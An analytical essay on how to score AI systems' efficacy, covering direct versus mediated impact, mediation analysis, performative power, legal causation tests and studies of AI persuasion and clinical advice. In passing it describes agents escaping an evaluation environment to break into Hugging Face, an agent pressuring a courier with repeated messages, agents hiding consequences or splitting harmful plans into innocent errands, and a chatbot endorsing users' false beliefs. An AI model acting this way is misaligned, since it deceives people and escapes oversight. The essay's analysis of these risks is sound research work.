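| **No person in between** | A driverless car takes a passenger home | An agent pays a supplier $50,000 |
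| **A person in between** | A courier delivers beer that an agent ordered | An investor makes an online trade that a chatbot recommended |

Chan and colleagues' definition does not mention physical objects. Shavit and colleagues write that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, but add that physical consequences can raise the stakes. Dung's position is less clear, because the definition of efficacy refers only to "the world" while the top grade requires action on the physical world. An agent that empties a bank account unsupervised satisfies the definition but can't reach the top grade.

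An agent that empties a bank account shouldn't be graded like the video-game AI, even though both act in virtual environments, because the account's owner can then no longer pay the rent. Very little outside a video game usually depends on what happens in it, but some games are exceptions. A program that plays online poker for real money acts in a virtual environment with strict rules, and its opponents can still lose their savings.

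The missing column in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 matrix, which left the adviser that executes trades without a score, also affects one of their own examples. They score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3 because it acts "primarily" in a mediated environment but can also shape the world more directly through API calls (requests from one program to another). ChatGPT-3.5, which cannot act online, scores E.2. In the matrix, a system that affects the real world can reach E.3 with intermediate impact in a mediated environment or constrained impact in a physical one. Neither describes an API call that deletes a file. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether the extra point stands for more influence over users or less need of them.

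### What a fourth column would have to say

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by their persistence, reversibility and consequences for others. The same criteria would also work for a fourth column, which could be called "direct digital".

| | Simulated | Mediated | Direct digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person act first? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Do effects reach the outside world? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
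| Does the agent itself move objects? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can someone undo the effect? | Usually, with a reset | Depends on what the person did | Depends on the action | Often not |

The column's categories would need clear definitions. Software that opens a floodgate or adjusts a drug pump belongs under "physical", where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already put controllers of critical infrastructure. A test environment belongs under "simulated" only if the agent cannot get out of it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time, so an assessor who classified them by the environment their developer intended would have scored them far too low.

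Reversibility is the hardest entry to fill in, because digital actions range from deleting a file, which an administrator can restore from a backup in minutes, to leaking a password, which nobody can recall once thousands of strangers have copied it. Scale varies just as much, since one command can delete a single record or a million, while a robot arm lifts one box at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat both as optional additions to the matrix, but a digital column can hardly do without them.

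Direct digital action would also need a value for *v*, the environment's part in the rule E = *i* + *v*, which is 1 for mediated and 2 for physical environments. If *v* were 1, an agent that sends money would score the same as one with equal control that can only recommend sending it, and the matrix would not reflect directness. If *v* were 2, an agent that makes substantial, lasting changes to other people's software would score E.4, the same as the Waymo car. That is reasonable for a hospital's records but harsh for a shop's website with a daily backup. One could use 2 for effects that nobody can undo and 1.5 for the rest, though 1.5 would be as arbitrary as the existing whole-number values.

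### The power to refuse

The best reason to count only direct impact is that people can refuse to act for a system that depends on them. Dung makes this argument when discussing whether AI could disempower humanity. A system without efficacy relies on people for everything it brings about, which limits its influence, because they can stop helping if they notice that it is working against their interests. If a system acts directly, people can't stop it by withholding their help.

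In one case, an AI agent could contact a person directly but needed him to make a physical delivery. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers signed up to RentAHuman, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials for an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him as well.

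But the agent could ask somebody else. Suppose each person it approaches has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request, and they decide independently.

| Whose help the agent needs | Chance that the request fails |
|---|---|
| One particular person | 90% |
| Two particular people, who must both agree | 99% |
| Any one of 50 people | 0.5% |

The last figure is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, which assumes that each person decides independently. It is too low for an obviously criminal request, because most people would refuse for the same reason. Still, a bank employee whose signature the agent needs provides much better protection than a courier it can replace within the hour. Dung's argument therefore works well when the agent depends on one such employee, but badly when it can hire from a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of profiles.

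People also have to know that a request is harmful to have a reason to refuse it. Dung concedes that an AI system without efficacy could cause massive harm by deceiving the people it deals with. The system might not even have to lie. Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into legal errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event, and gives each to a different person, who could refuse but has no reason to. Similarly, Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that may send email but may not take some other action. It could persuade an outsider to take that action while hiding the likely consequences from its own user, so the outsider, rather than the user, would stand between the output and the effect.

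Some people would knowingly help an AI system cause harm. Dung acknowledges that people could deliberately use AI systems to suppress or kill others. The user's power to refuse then protects nobody, because the user wants the harm.

The argument therefore justifies treating direct impact as more dangerous than mediated impact of the same size, but not counting mediated impact as zero, which would make sense only if people reliably refused every harmful request. A practical reason to measure direct impact separately is that it is easier to trace. A bank's log shows whether anyone had to confirm a payment, but logs rarely record what a reader did with a chatbot's advice. Dung likewise thinks observers can usually tell how far a system relies on other people's intentional help, except in cases of deception.

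Dung's last concession is that systems without efficacy may find ways to gain it over time. They may not need to, because people give it to them. Krook points out that an agent can hire people only after a user has given it card details or login credentials. The user can refuse at that point, but someone who connects a bank account and turns off approvals is agreeing in advance to every later payment.

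## Mediated impact: acting through people who use the output

A chatbot with no tools or money can affect the world only if somebody acts on what it writes. Suppose it warns a patient that two medicines are dangerous together. The patient believes the warning, decides to skip the evening pill and skips it, and the missed dose makes the patient better or worse. The chain runs from output to belief, decision, act and effect, and it can break at any step. The patient might doubt the warning, believe it but take the pill anyway, or decide to skip the pill but take it out of habit. The missed dose might also make no difference.

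An effect needs every step, so the fractions multiply. Suppose a chatbot gives advice a million times in a month, and 20% of the advice concerns a real choice. (The figures for chatbots, invoices, shopping and loans that follow are invented.) The rest goes to people who are curious, doing homework or past the point of choosing. If the advice changes 5% of the real choices, and everyone who decides differently also acts differently, the result is

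1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10,000 changed acts

Perhaps 60% of the users with a real choice do what the chatbot recommends, but 55% would have done the same thing anyway, so the chatbot changes what only 5% do. A company that counted everyone who followed the advice would report 120,000 acts, twelve times the 10,000 that the chatbot caused. Those 10,000 acts also vary in importance, since some users are choosing a film and others a medicine.

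### Systems that both act and advise

A chatbot without tools has only mediated effects. Many agents also act directly, and statisticians use mediation analysis to separate the direct and mediated parts of an effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the standard definitions.

Suppose the invoice agent pays routine invoices itself and flags doubtful ones for a clerk. Because of the flags, the clerk starts dealing with doubtful invoices first thing in the morning. That habit would help even without the agent, but it helps more when the agent pays the routine ones.

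| Agent | How the clerk works | Invoices paid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Off | As without the agent | 9,500 |
| On | As without the agent | 9,600 |
| Off | As with the agent | 9,650 |
| On | As with the agent | 9,900 |

Let *x* be 1 if the agent is on and 0 if it is off, let Z(*x*) be how the clerk works for each value of *x*, and let Y be the number of invoices paid on time. Pearl's definitions, which average over people or cases, give these results.

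| Effect | Definition | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | 400 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | 100 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)) | 150 |

The direct and indirect effects account for 250 of the 400 invoices. The other 150 depend on the agent and the clerk's new habit together. In a linear model where neither changes the other's effect, the indirect effect equals the total minus the direct effect. Here that subtraction gives 300, twice the natural indirect effect. Both 150 and 300 are therefore defensible answers to how much of the agent's impact is mediated, and an assessor who gives only one should explain which it is.

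Direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots. Similarly, an invoice agent might catch many duplicate bills while the clerk, who has come to trust it, stops looking for them. Counting only what the agent does itself would then overstate its efficacy.

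Pearl's other measure, the *controlled* direct effect, fixes the intermediate step at a level the analyst chooses. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at what the patient would take without the drug, which is none. If the analyst fixes aspirin at a normal dose, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is positive.

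An agent that needs approval for every payment resembles this drug. Without the agent, the clerk has nothing to approve. Holding approvals at zero when the agent is present therefore gives a natural direct effect of zero, the same result as asking what would happen if the clerk did nothing. Assuming instead that the clerk approves everything gives a controlled direct effect equal to all the payments the agent proposes, which is more useful to a firm that suspects its clerk of approving without reading.

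Natural effects are hard to measure. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits the idea to Robins and Greenland, who in 1992 called the natural direct effect "pure". They pointed out that measuring it requires observing the same person both with and without the treatment, which an ordinary randomized trial cannot do. A firm can sometimes approximate this by hiding its AI agent's messages. If the clerk never sees the flags and works as before, the firm can observe the 9,600 invoices in the second row of the table.

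"Direct" in this method means only that no other variable in the model comes between cause and effect. An analyst who included the bank's payment software as an intermediate step would class every payment as indirect. To measure direct impact in the sense that matters for AI agents, the analyst must include only human decisions and acts as intermediate steps.

### Performative power

Nobody can trace the separate chains of belief and decision for a system with millions of users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that skips the steps in between. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in a population that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

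P = sup (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

| Symbol | Meaning | For a shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| u, N | One person in the population, and the number of people | A user, and the number of users |
| f | An action the firm could take, from a set F of possible actions | A new way of ranking products |
| z(u) | Data about the person as things stand | Weekly spending now |
| z_f(u) | What those data would be if the firm took action f | Weekly spending under the new ranking |
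| dist | The distance between the two | The difference in dollars, ignoring its direction |
| E | The average over chance | Ordinary weekly variation |
| Σ | The sum over everyone in the population | All users |
| sup | The largest value over all actions in F (strictly, the smallest number that none of them exceeds) | The ranking that changes spending most |

Suppose the assistant has three users, and the firm is able to make only two changes.

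| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average change | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 | $20 | $30 | | $60 |
| Promote expensive brands | $12 | $20 | $34 | $2.00 | $66 |
| Promote a rival range | $5 | $25 | $30 | $3.33 | $60 |

The firm's performative power is $3.33, even though total spending stays the same. Two of its three users change what they spend, but this would not appear in the firm's accounts. Performative power measures gross rather than net effects because the distance ignores direction.

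P measures potential impact because the supremum covers everything the firm could do. Without the supremum, the formula gives the realized impact of a change the firm has made, measured against the previous algorithm. This realized impact is a lower bound on P, because a firm that has moved people by a certain amount could move them by at least that much.

Hardt and colleagues derive a lower bound on a search company's performative power from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the top position rather than the second produced 0.0048 more clicks each time it appeared. They treat every search as a separate person and assume that one person's advertisements do not affect another's clicks, so the company's performative power is at least 0.0048. They call this influence substantial because it is a 21% increase over the second position's average of 0.02326 clicks.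 The increase also amounts to only one extra click in about 208 searches. Which of these figures matters depends on how many searches there are.

The formula measures change from the current algorithm, so P leaves out the effects the system already has, unless F includes switching it off. Switching off the chatbot that gives advice a million times would change 10,000 acts. If a changed act counts as a distance of 1 and an unchanged act as 0, the chatbot owner's performative power is at least 0.01 per conversation.

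Power also depends on how closely a firm can fit its output to each user. Raising a single cutoff score for everybody moves only the people near the cutoff, whereas a firm that can treat each person differently can move each one as far as that person will go. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalization maximizes performative power in their model of a monopoly. Chatbots are about as personalized as a mass product can be. Good alternatives reduce a firm's power, and in the simplest version of the model, two competing firms with interchangeable services have none. That result may be little reassurance if the competing products all run on one company's AI model, since a change to it would reach the users of every product.

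The measure describes a firm, which can retrain its AI system or rewrite the system's instructions, whereas the system can only choose among outputs. An assessor interested in the system's own efficacy should therefore let F be the set of things the system could write to its users. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm. A recommendation that persuades a million people to see a dentist could score the same as one that persuades them not to.

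### Does a free choice break the chain?

Another view is that the 10,000 changed acts belong entirely to the people who chose them. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the best-known theory of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* divides into three steps:

1. A cause is at least a condition that the effect needed in order to happen.
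2. Of the countless conditions that meet this requirement, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences are causes, and everything else is background.
3. Such an act or coincidence causes an effect only if no other free act or abnormal coincidence comes between them.

In a British case, *Kennedy (No 2)*, a man supplied heroin to a drug user, who injected it and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. By the same reasoning, if an investor freely buys shares that a chatbot recommended, the investor, not the chatbot, causes the purchase.

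The theory has attractions. Honoré argued, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, that people would lose their sense of identity if they had to share every success with everyone who made it possible. A student's exam result, for example, would belong equally to their parents, teachers and doctor. The theory also fits how people ordinarily talk about causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the theory's two main principles, abnormality and choice.

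Courts do not apply it consistently, however. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The officer acted deliberately enough to be liable for negligence, yet the shot did not break the chain between the suspect and the death. In another case, *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who lived in constant pain until doctors in Belgium ended his life at his request. His decision was considered and voluntary, but the Court of Appeal still let a jury decide whether the attacker had caused his death. (The jury did not convict her of murder.)

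*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that one person can cause another's voluntary act. For Feinberg, the more predictable a reaction is, the less it breaks the causal connection. How much persuasion the person needed also matters. If a chatbot mentions a risky investment once to a habitual gambler, who then buys it, the purchase is mostly the gambler's own doing. The purchase is much more the chatbot's doing if it took thirty conversations to persuade a cautious saver.

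Feinberg's test gives an odd result for systems with many users. Each piece of advice has only a 5% chance of changing a real choice, so no single change is very expectable. But if the users decide independently, the monthly total of changed choices will fall within about 200 of 10,000 in 95% of months. The company could therefore foresee the approximate total, even though it could not have predicted what any one user would do.

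Even the stricter doctrine allows for some mediated impact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several conditions for an act to break the causal chain, one of which is that the person acts independently of any motive the earlier party supplied. If a chatbot explains a lock to someone already determined to commit a burglary, the burglar's choice breaks the chain because the chatbot supplied only the means. But an angry employee whom the chatbot talks into the burglary is acting on a motive it supplied, so the employee's choice does not break the chain, however freely it was made.

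The best reply to Hart and Honoré comes from their ally Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who defended the doctrine but admitted that it is not "a scientific theory about the universe", since researchers can and do study what influences human behavior. The doctrine is a rule for deciding who is responsible, whereas efficacy is a matter of impact. An experiment could measure the impact of advice by giving it to a random half of the users. If more people in that half bought the shares than in the other half, the advice changed how many people bought them, even though every buyer chose freely.

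Such an experiment would not identify the people whose decisions the advice had changed. Most decisions rest on several reasons, and it is often impossible to know whether a particular person would have decided differently without one of them. An assessor could therefore be confident that advice had changed about 10,000 acts without being able to name anyone whose act it had changed. This would be a serious problem for a court deciding one investor's claim, but an assessor can score the whole system without the names.

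### Three legal tests

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide when a person's involvement makes a cause indirect. Their tests serve different purposes, but each contains a usable definition of mediation.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also warned that treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection.

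On this test, a person who nearly always follows the output hardly counts as an intermediary. But a person can follow an output without being influenced by it. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and would have refused 900 of them anyway after reading their bank statements. The bank follows the score 97% of the time, but the score changes only 70 decisions, and those 70 refusals are its mediated impact. An applicant's legal rights may still depend on the 97%.

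The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems partly according to their influence on decisions. It treats systems in certain sensitive fields, including hiring and lending, as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, and preparation for an assessment. It never covers systems that profile people. Under the Act's preamble, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision. A program that sorts job applications by date could be exempt, but one that scores the applicants could not, even if recruiters often overruled it.

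The exemption depends on what a system is meant to do, which the provider has to assess before putting it on the market. The test therefore concerns potential impact, whereas the credit-score ruling depends on what banks actually do. The exemption's weak point is that a task that seems preparatory can still affect the decision. A program that condenses each application to half a page might seem merely preparatory, but if it leaves out the reason for a two-year gap in someone's career, the recruiter may reject that person because of the gap.

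The law of war has a far narrower idea of directness. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the harm must normally follow from their act "in one causal step", though an act can also qualify as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, stress that this is not a but-for test. Making a weapon is indirect even if the attack could not have happened without it. Someone who keeps watch during an ambush takes a direct part, even if no lookout was needed. A delay before the harm does not make an act indirect, so laying a mine counts as direct participation even if the mine explodes much later.

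Saito and colleagues apply the test to civilians who use AI in cyberattacks. A volunteer who drafts an attack program with a chatbot's help and then launches it is one step from the harm. A person whom an AI system has persuaded to cause harm is also one step away, because that person remains the proximate cause. But if a hacker gives a team of AI agents a goal and does nothing further, the agents make the decisions that produce the harm, many steps after the hacker's last act. The existing categories then group the hacker with weapons manufacturers, which Saito and colleagues consider contrary to the law's purpose.

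The same attack is a fully direct effect of the agents' actions, because no person stands between those actions and the damage. As the agents decide more for themselves, their impact becomes more direct and the hacker's becomes less direct. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on whose act one starts from, and an account of efficacy has to start from the system's output.

Applied to a refused loan, the tests give different answers about the credit score.

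| Test | The bank almost always follows the score | The bank weighs the score against other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Draws strongly" (credit-score ruling) | The score is itself the decision | The score is probably only advice |
| "Materially influencing" (AI Act) | The score has influence | The score has influence |
| "One causal step" (law of war) | The score is an indirect cause | The score is an indirect cause |

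The AI Act's test is the closest fit for defining mediated impact because it is based on whether the output affects the outcome. But it gives only a yes or no answer, and an efficacy score has to measure how large the effect is.

### Books and calculators

If efficacy includes what people do because of an output, then a popular cookbook that has changed millions of dinners has high efficacy, and so do the calculators that engineers have relied on for thousands of bridges. Critics can fairly object that a measure of agency should not rank a cookbook above a warehouse robot.

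One possible limit is goal-directedness. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, an entity that pursues no goal is not an agent. This excludes a cookbook, whatever its efficacy, because the goals belong to its writer. The calculator is harder to exclude, because one could describe it as pursuing the single goal of a correct answer, and the scheme's lowest grade of goal complexity above zero requires only a single goal pursued fairly directly.

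Responsiveness to the user is a better limit on what counts as mediated impact. A chatbot can ask about allergies and change a recipe, while a cookbook gives every reader the same one, including a reader with a nut allergy. The formula for performative power gives a similar result. Once a book is in print, the only available action is to leave it unchanged, so the largest change that action could cause is zero. The owner of an online encyclopedia can still rewrite its entries.

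A calculator gives different answers when its user presses different keys, but the user has already fixed the whole task. Saito and colleagues grade instructions to AI systems on a five-level scale, according to how much the user specifies. At one end, the person specifies the target, the method and every step, as in a calculation. At the other, the person states only an objective, such as "make my savings grow", and the system works out the rest. The less the user has specified, the more the result depends on the system's choices.

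This limit can be drawn more precisely by looking at what the system does when the person fails to act. The agent that was trying to get a reporter to deliver flowers sent him ten messages in a day after he hesitated. A system that changes its approach until somebody acts is using people to reach a goal, which is much closer to agency than supplying information for people to use, as a calculator does.

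A strict baseline, which compares a system's effect with that of its nearest substitute, excludes calculators but also excludes much of what chatbots do. The engineer's calculator has zero effect by this measure because any other calculator would have given the same answer. A chatbot also has zero effect if its rivals would all have given the same advice, even though that advice may have changed thousands of decisions.

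One could also accept that the cookbook has high efficacy. It would score zero for autonomy and goals, so nobody who saw its whole profile would take it for an agent. That position is consistent, but it fails when a regulator uses the efficacy score alone. Requiring both a goal and some responsiveness is safer, even though neither has a sharp boundary. This requirement would include a video site's recommendation algorithm, which adjusts to every click to keep people watching, but exclude a web page of investment tips.

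### Systems that only observe

Suppose a network of cameras watches a forest for smoke and alerts the fire service. It cannot physically act, but one alert could lead to the evacuation of a town. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 matrix, the system seems to qualify both for E.0, because it can only observe, and for at least E.2, because people act on its reports.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recall in *Performative Prediction* that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which have no causal power. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, for instance, drivers switch to that road and fill it. The same distinction applies to observations. Cameras that raise alarms may have a great deal of mediated impact, while cameras whose pictures nobody sees have none.

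If a report counts as an action, cameras that raise alarms do more than observe, and the E.0 no longer applies to them. The observation-only row is then almost empty, because few people pay for a monitor that no one reads. (Drivers may slow down for a camera even if it is broken. They are reacting to its presence and not to any output, so this is not mediated impact.)

A perfect forecasting record does not prove that a system merely observes. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true despite its own influence, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose an AI system forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. If it publishes nothing, 20% will. If it publishes a forecast, the fear it causes adds half of the forecast figure, so

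share who withdraw = 20% + ½ × forecast

A forecast of 20% would be wrong because it would lead 30% to withdraw, but a forecast of 40% would lead exactly 40% to withdraw. The system's record would then look perfectly accurate, even though its forecast had doubled the withdrawals.

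## How far people act on what AI systems tell them

The chatbot that changed 5% of its users' real choices was an invented example. Real figures are scarce because a chatbot's owner can see what people ask but seldom what they do afterward. Some researchers look in the conversations for signs that people acted on the advice. Others run experiments in which only some people get the advice, then compare what the groups think or do.

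### Signs of action in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot between December 12 and 19, 2025, looking for harm to users' own judgment. They say a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, if a user suspects colleagues of spying and Claude answers that a few coincidences prove it, that answer could distort the user's view of reality. If the user then sends the colleagues an angry accusation, the disempowerment has become actual.

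To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a minor factual error counted as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, the model looked for evidence in the same conversation that the harm had happened. For beliefs, the evidence was that the user had adopted a false claim or acted on it. For actions, it was usually regret, such as users saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent.

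| What could be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In this sample, 0.048% is about 720 conversations and 0.018% is about 270. Some users canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted sending them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. For that chatbot, 0.018% would be 18,000 a day.

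It would be wrong to divide 0.048 by 0.076 and conclude that 63% of the severe cases ended in actual distortion, because the 0.048% includes moderate cases and the 0.076% excludes them. Sharma and colleagues describe how beliefs get distorted using 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. If those were all such conversations in the sample, about 10% of them showed signs of actual distortion. The corresponding number of conversations for actions is 13,172, which would give 2%. Even these percentages don't measure how often the potential was realized, because they count only users who revealed what had happened before the conversation ended.

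Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of actual distortion are probably higher, partly because they examined each conversation separately and so missed anyone who followed Claude's advice, regretted it and never came back to say so. People who hold a false belief also rarely know that it is false, and most users who had adopted one were still convinced of it. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with signs of distorted beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with signs of distorted actions got one much less often.

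Other problems could make the figures too high. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points, which is more than the entire figure for actions. The study also has no baseline. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already suspected, and some of them would have acted on their suspicions anyway. So 0.048% may understate how many users held false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, but overstate how many false beliefs Claude caused.

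The figures also measure harm, which is much narrower than uptake. The 0.018% includes people who sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, but not those who were pleased with the result, even though both groups acted on the output.

### Opinions and signatures

Experiments can supply the missing baseline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with a model that argued for a set position, so the results measure what people said they thought. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted their agreement 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. That implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

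Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, leading models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

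The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They had less effect on donations, leading participants in the first experiment, who had a bonus of between 50p and £4, to give the campaign's sponsor an average of 8p more.

Changes in opinion were a poor guide to changes in behavior. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, telling the model to rely on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model combine all the others, gained 23.7 points. The correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was only 0.18. In the first experiment, the same correlation across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation was 0.05. Neither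 correlation differed significantly from zero, but with so few data points the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so they don't prove that the two effects are unrelated.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. Political scientists call the first kind of change persuasion and the second mobilization. An AI system's output can therefore lead someone to act without changing the belief behind the act, and an assessor who measured only opinions would miss many of the extra signatures.

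The conditions were favorable, since the researchers paid participants to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. It is not known whether a chatbot could persuade as many people to get vaccinated or change their diet. The experiments also did not test whether the additional signatures affected any policy.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside a paid experiment, people have to encounter an argument before it can influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to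 everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have moved about 1% of voters and the open conversation 21%.

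Velez and colleagues emphasize how rarely persuasive conversations come up in ordinary use. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But their figures indicate that limited reach explains the smaller part of the gap. Assignment to the group raised the chance of encountering an argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points, so

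average effect = 0.51 × effect on the people reached

An average effect of 0.034 implies an effect of roughly 0.07 on the 51% of people reached. If the hidden arguments had worked as well on them as the open conversation did, the average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach alone would thus have cut the effect roughly in half, and the arguments' weakness cut it by a further factor of five.

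The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden argument could have come weeks before the measurement. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. That comparison is weaker evidence, because what users talked about determined who was in the group.

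A company might sway users more if it pushed harder, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, but it would also risk losing customers. Even with these restrained instructions, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues measured only opinions, and given the petition results, it would be rash to infer from those opinions how users would have acted.

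### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Doctors are trained to judge advice about a patient and have a duty to do so, but they sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

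| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop in the first row overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right ones presumably helped. If these radiologists would have rated 65% of mammograms correctly by themselves (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45. The experiment is also a poor guide to how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and radiologists who used one would probably learn to distrust it.

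*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included their baseline accuracy. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

Doctors can also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone outscored the physicians without access by 16 points, about eight times the margin for physicians with access.

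Most of the model's potential contribution therefore never reached the diagnosis. The scores do not show why. Some physicians may have read the right answer and overruled it, while others may never have asked a question that would have produced it. The result is also not typical of every setting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in how physicians managed patients, and that benefits may be larger when physicians are trained to use AI.

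More experienced doctors seem to be less influenced by AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians recognize rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the models' answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared.

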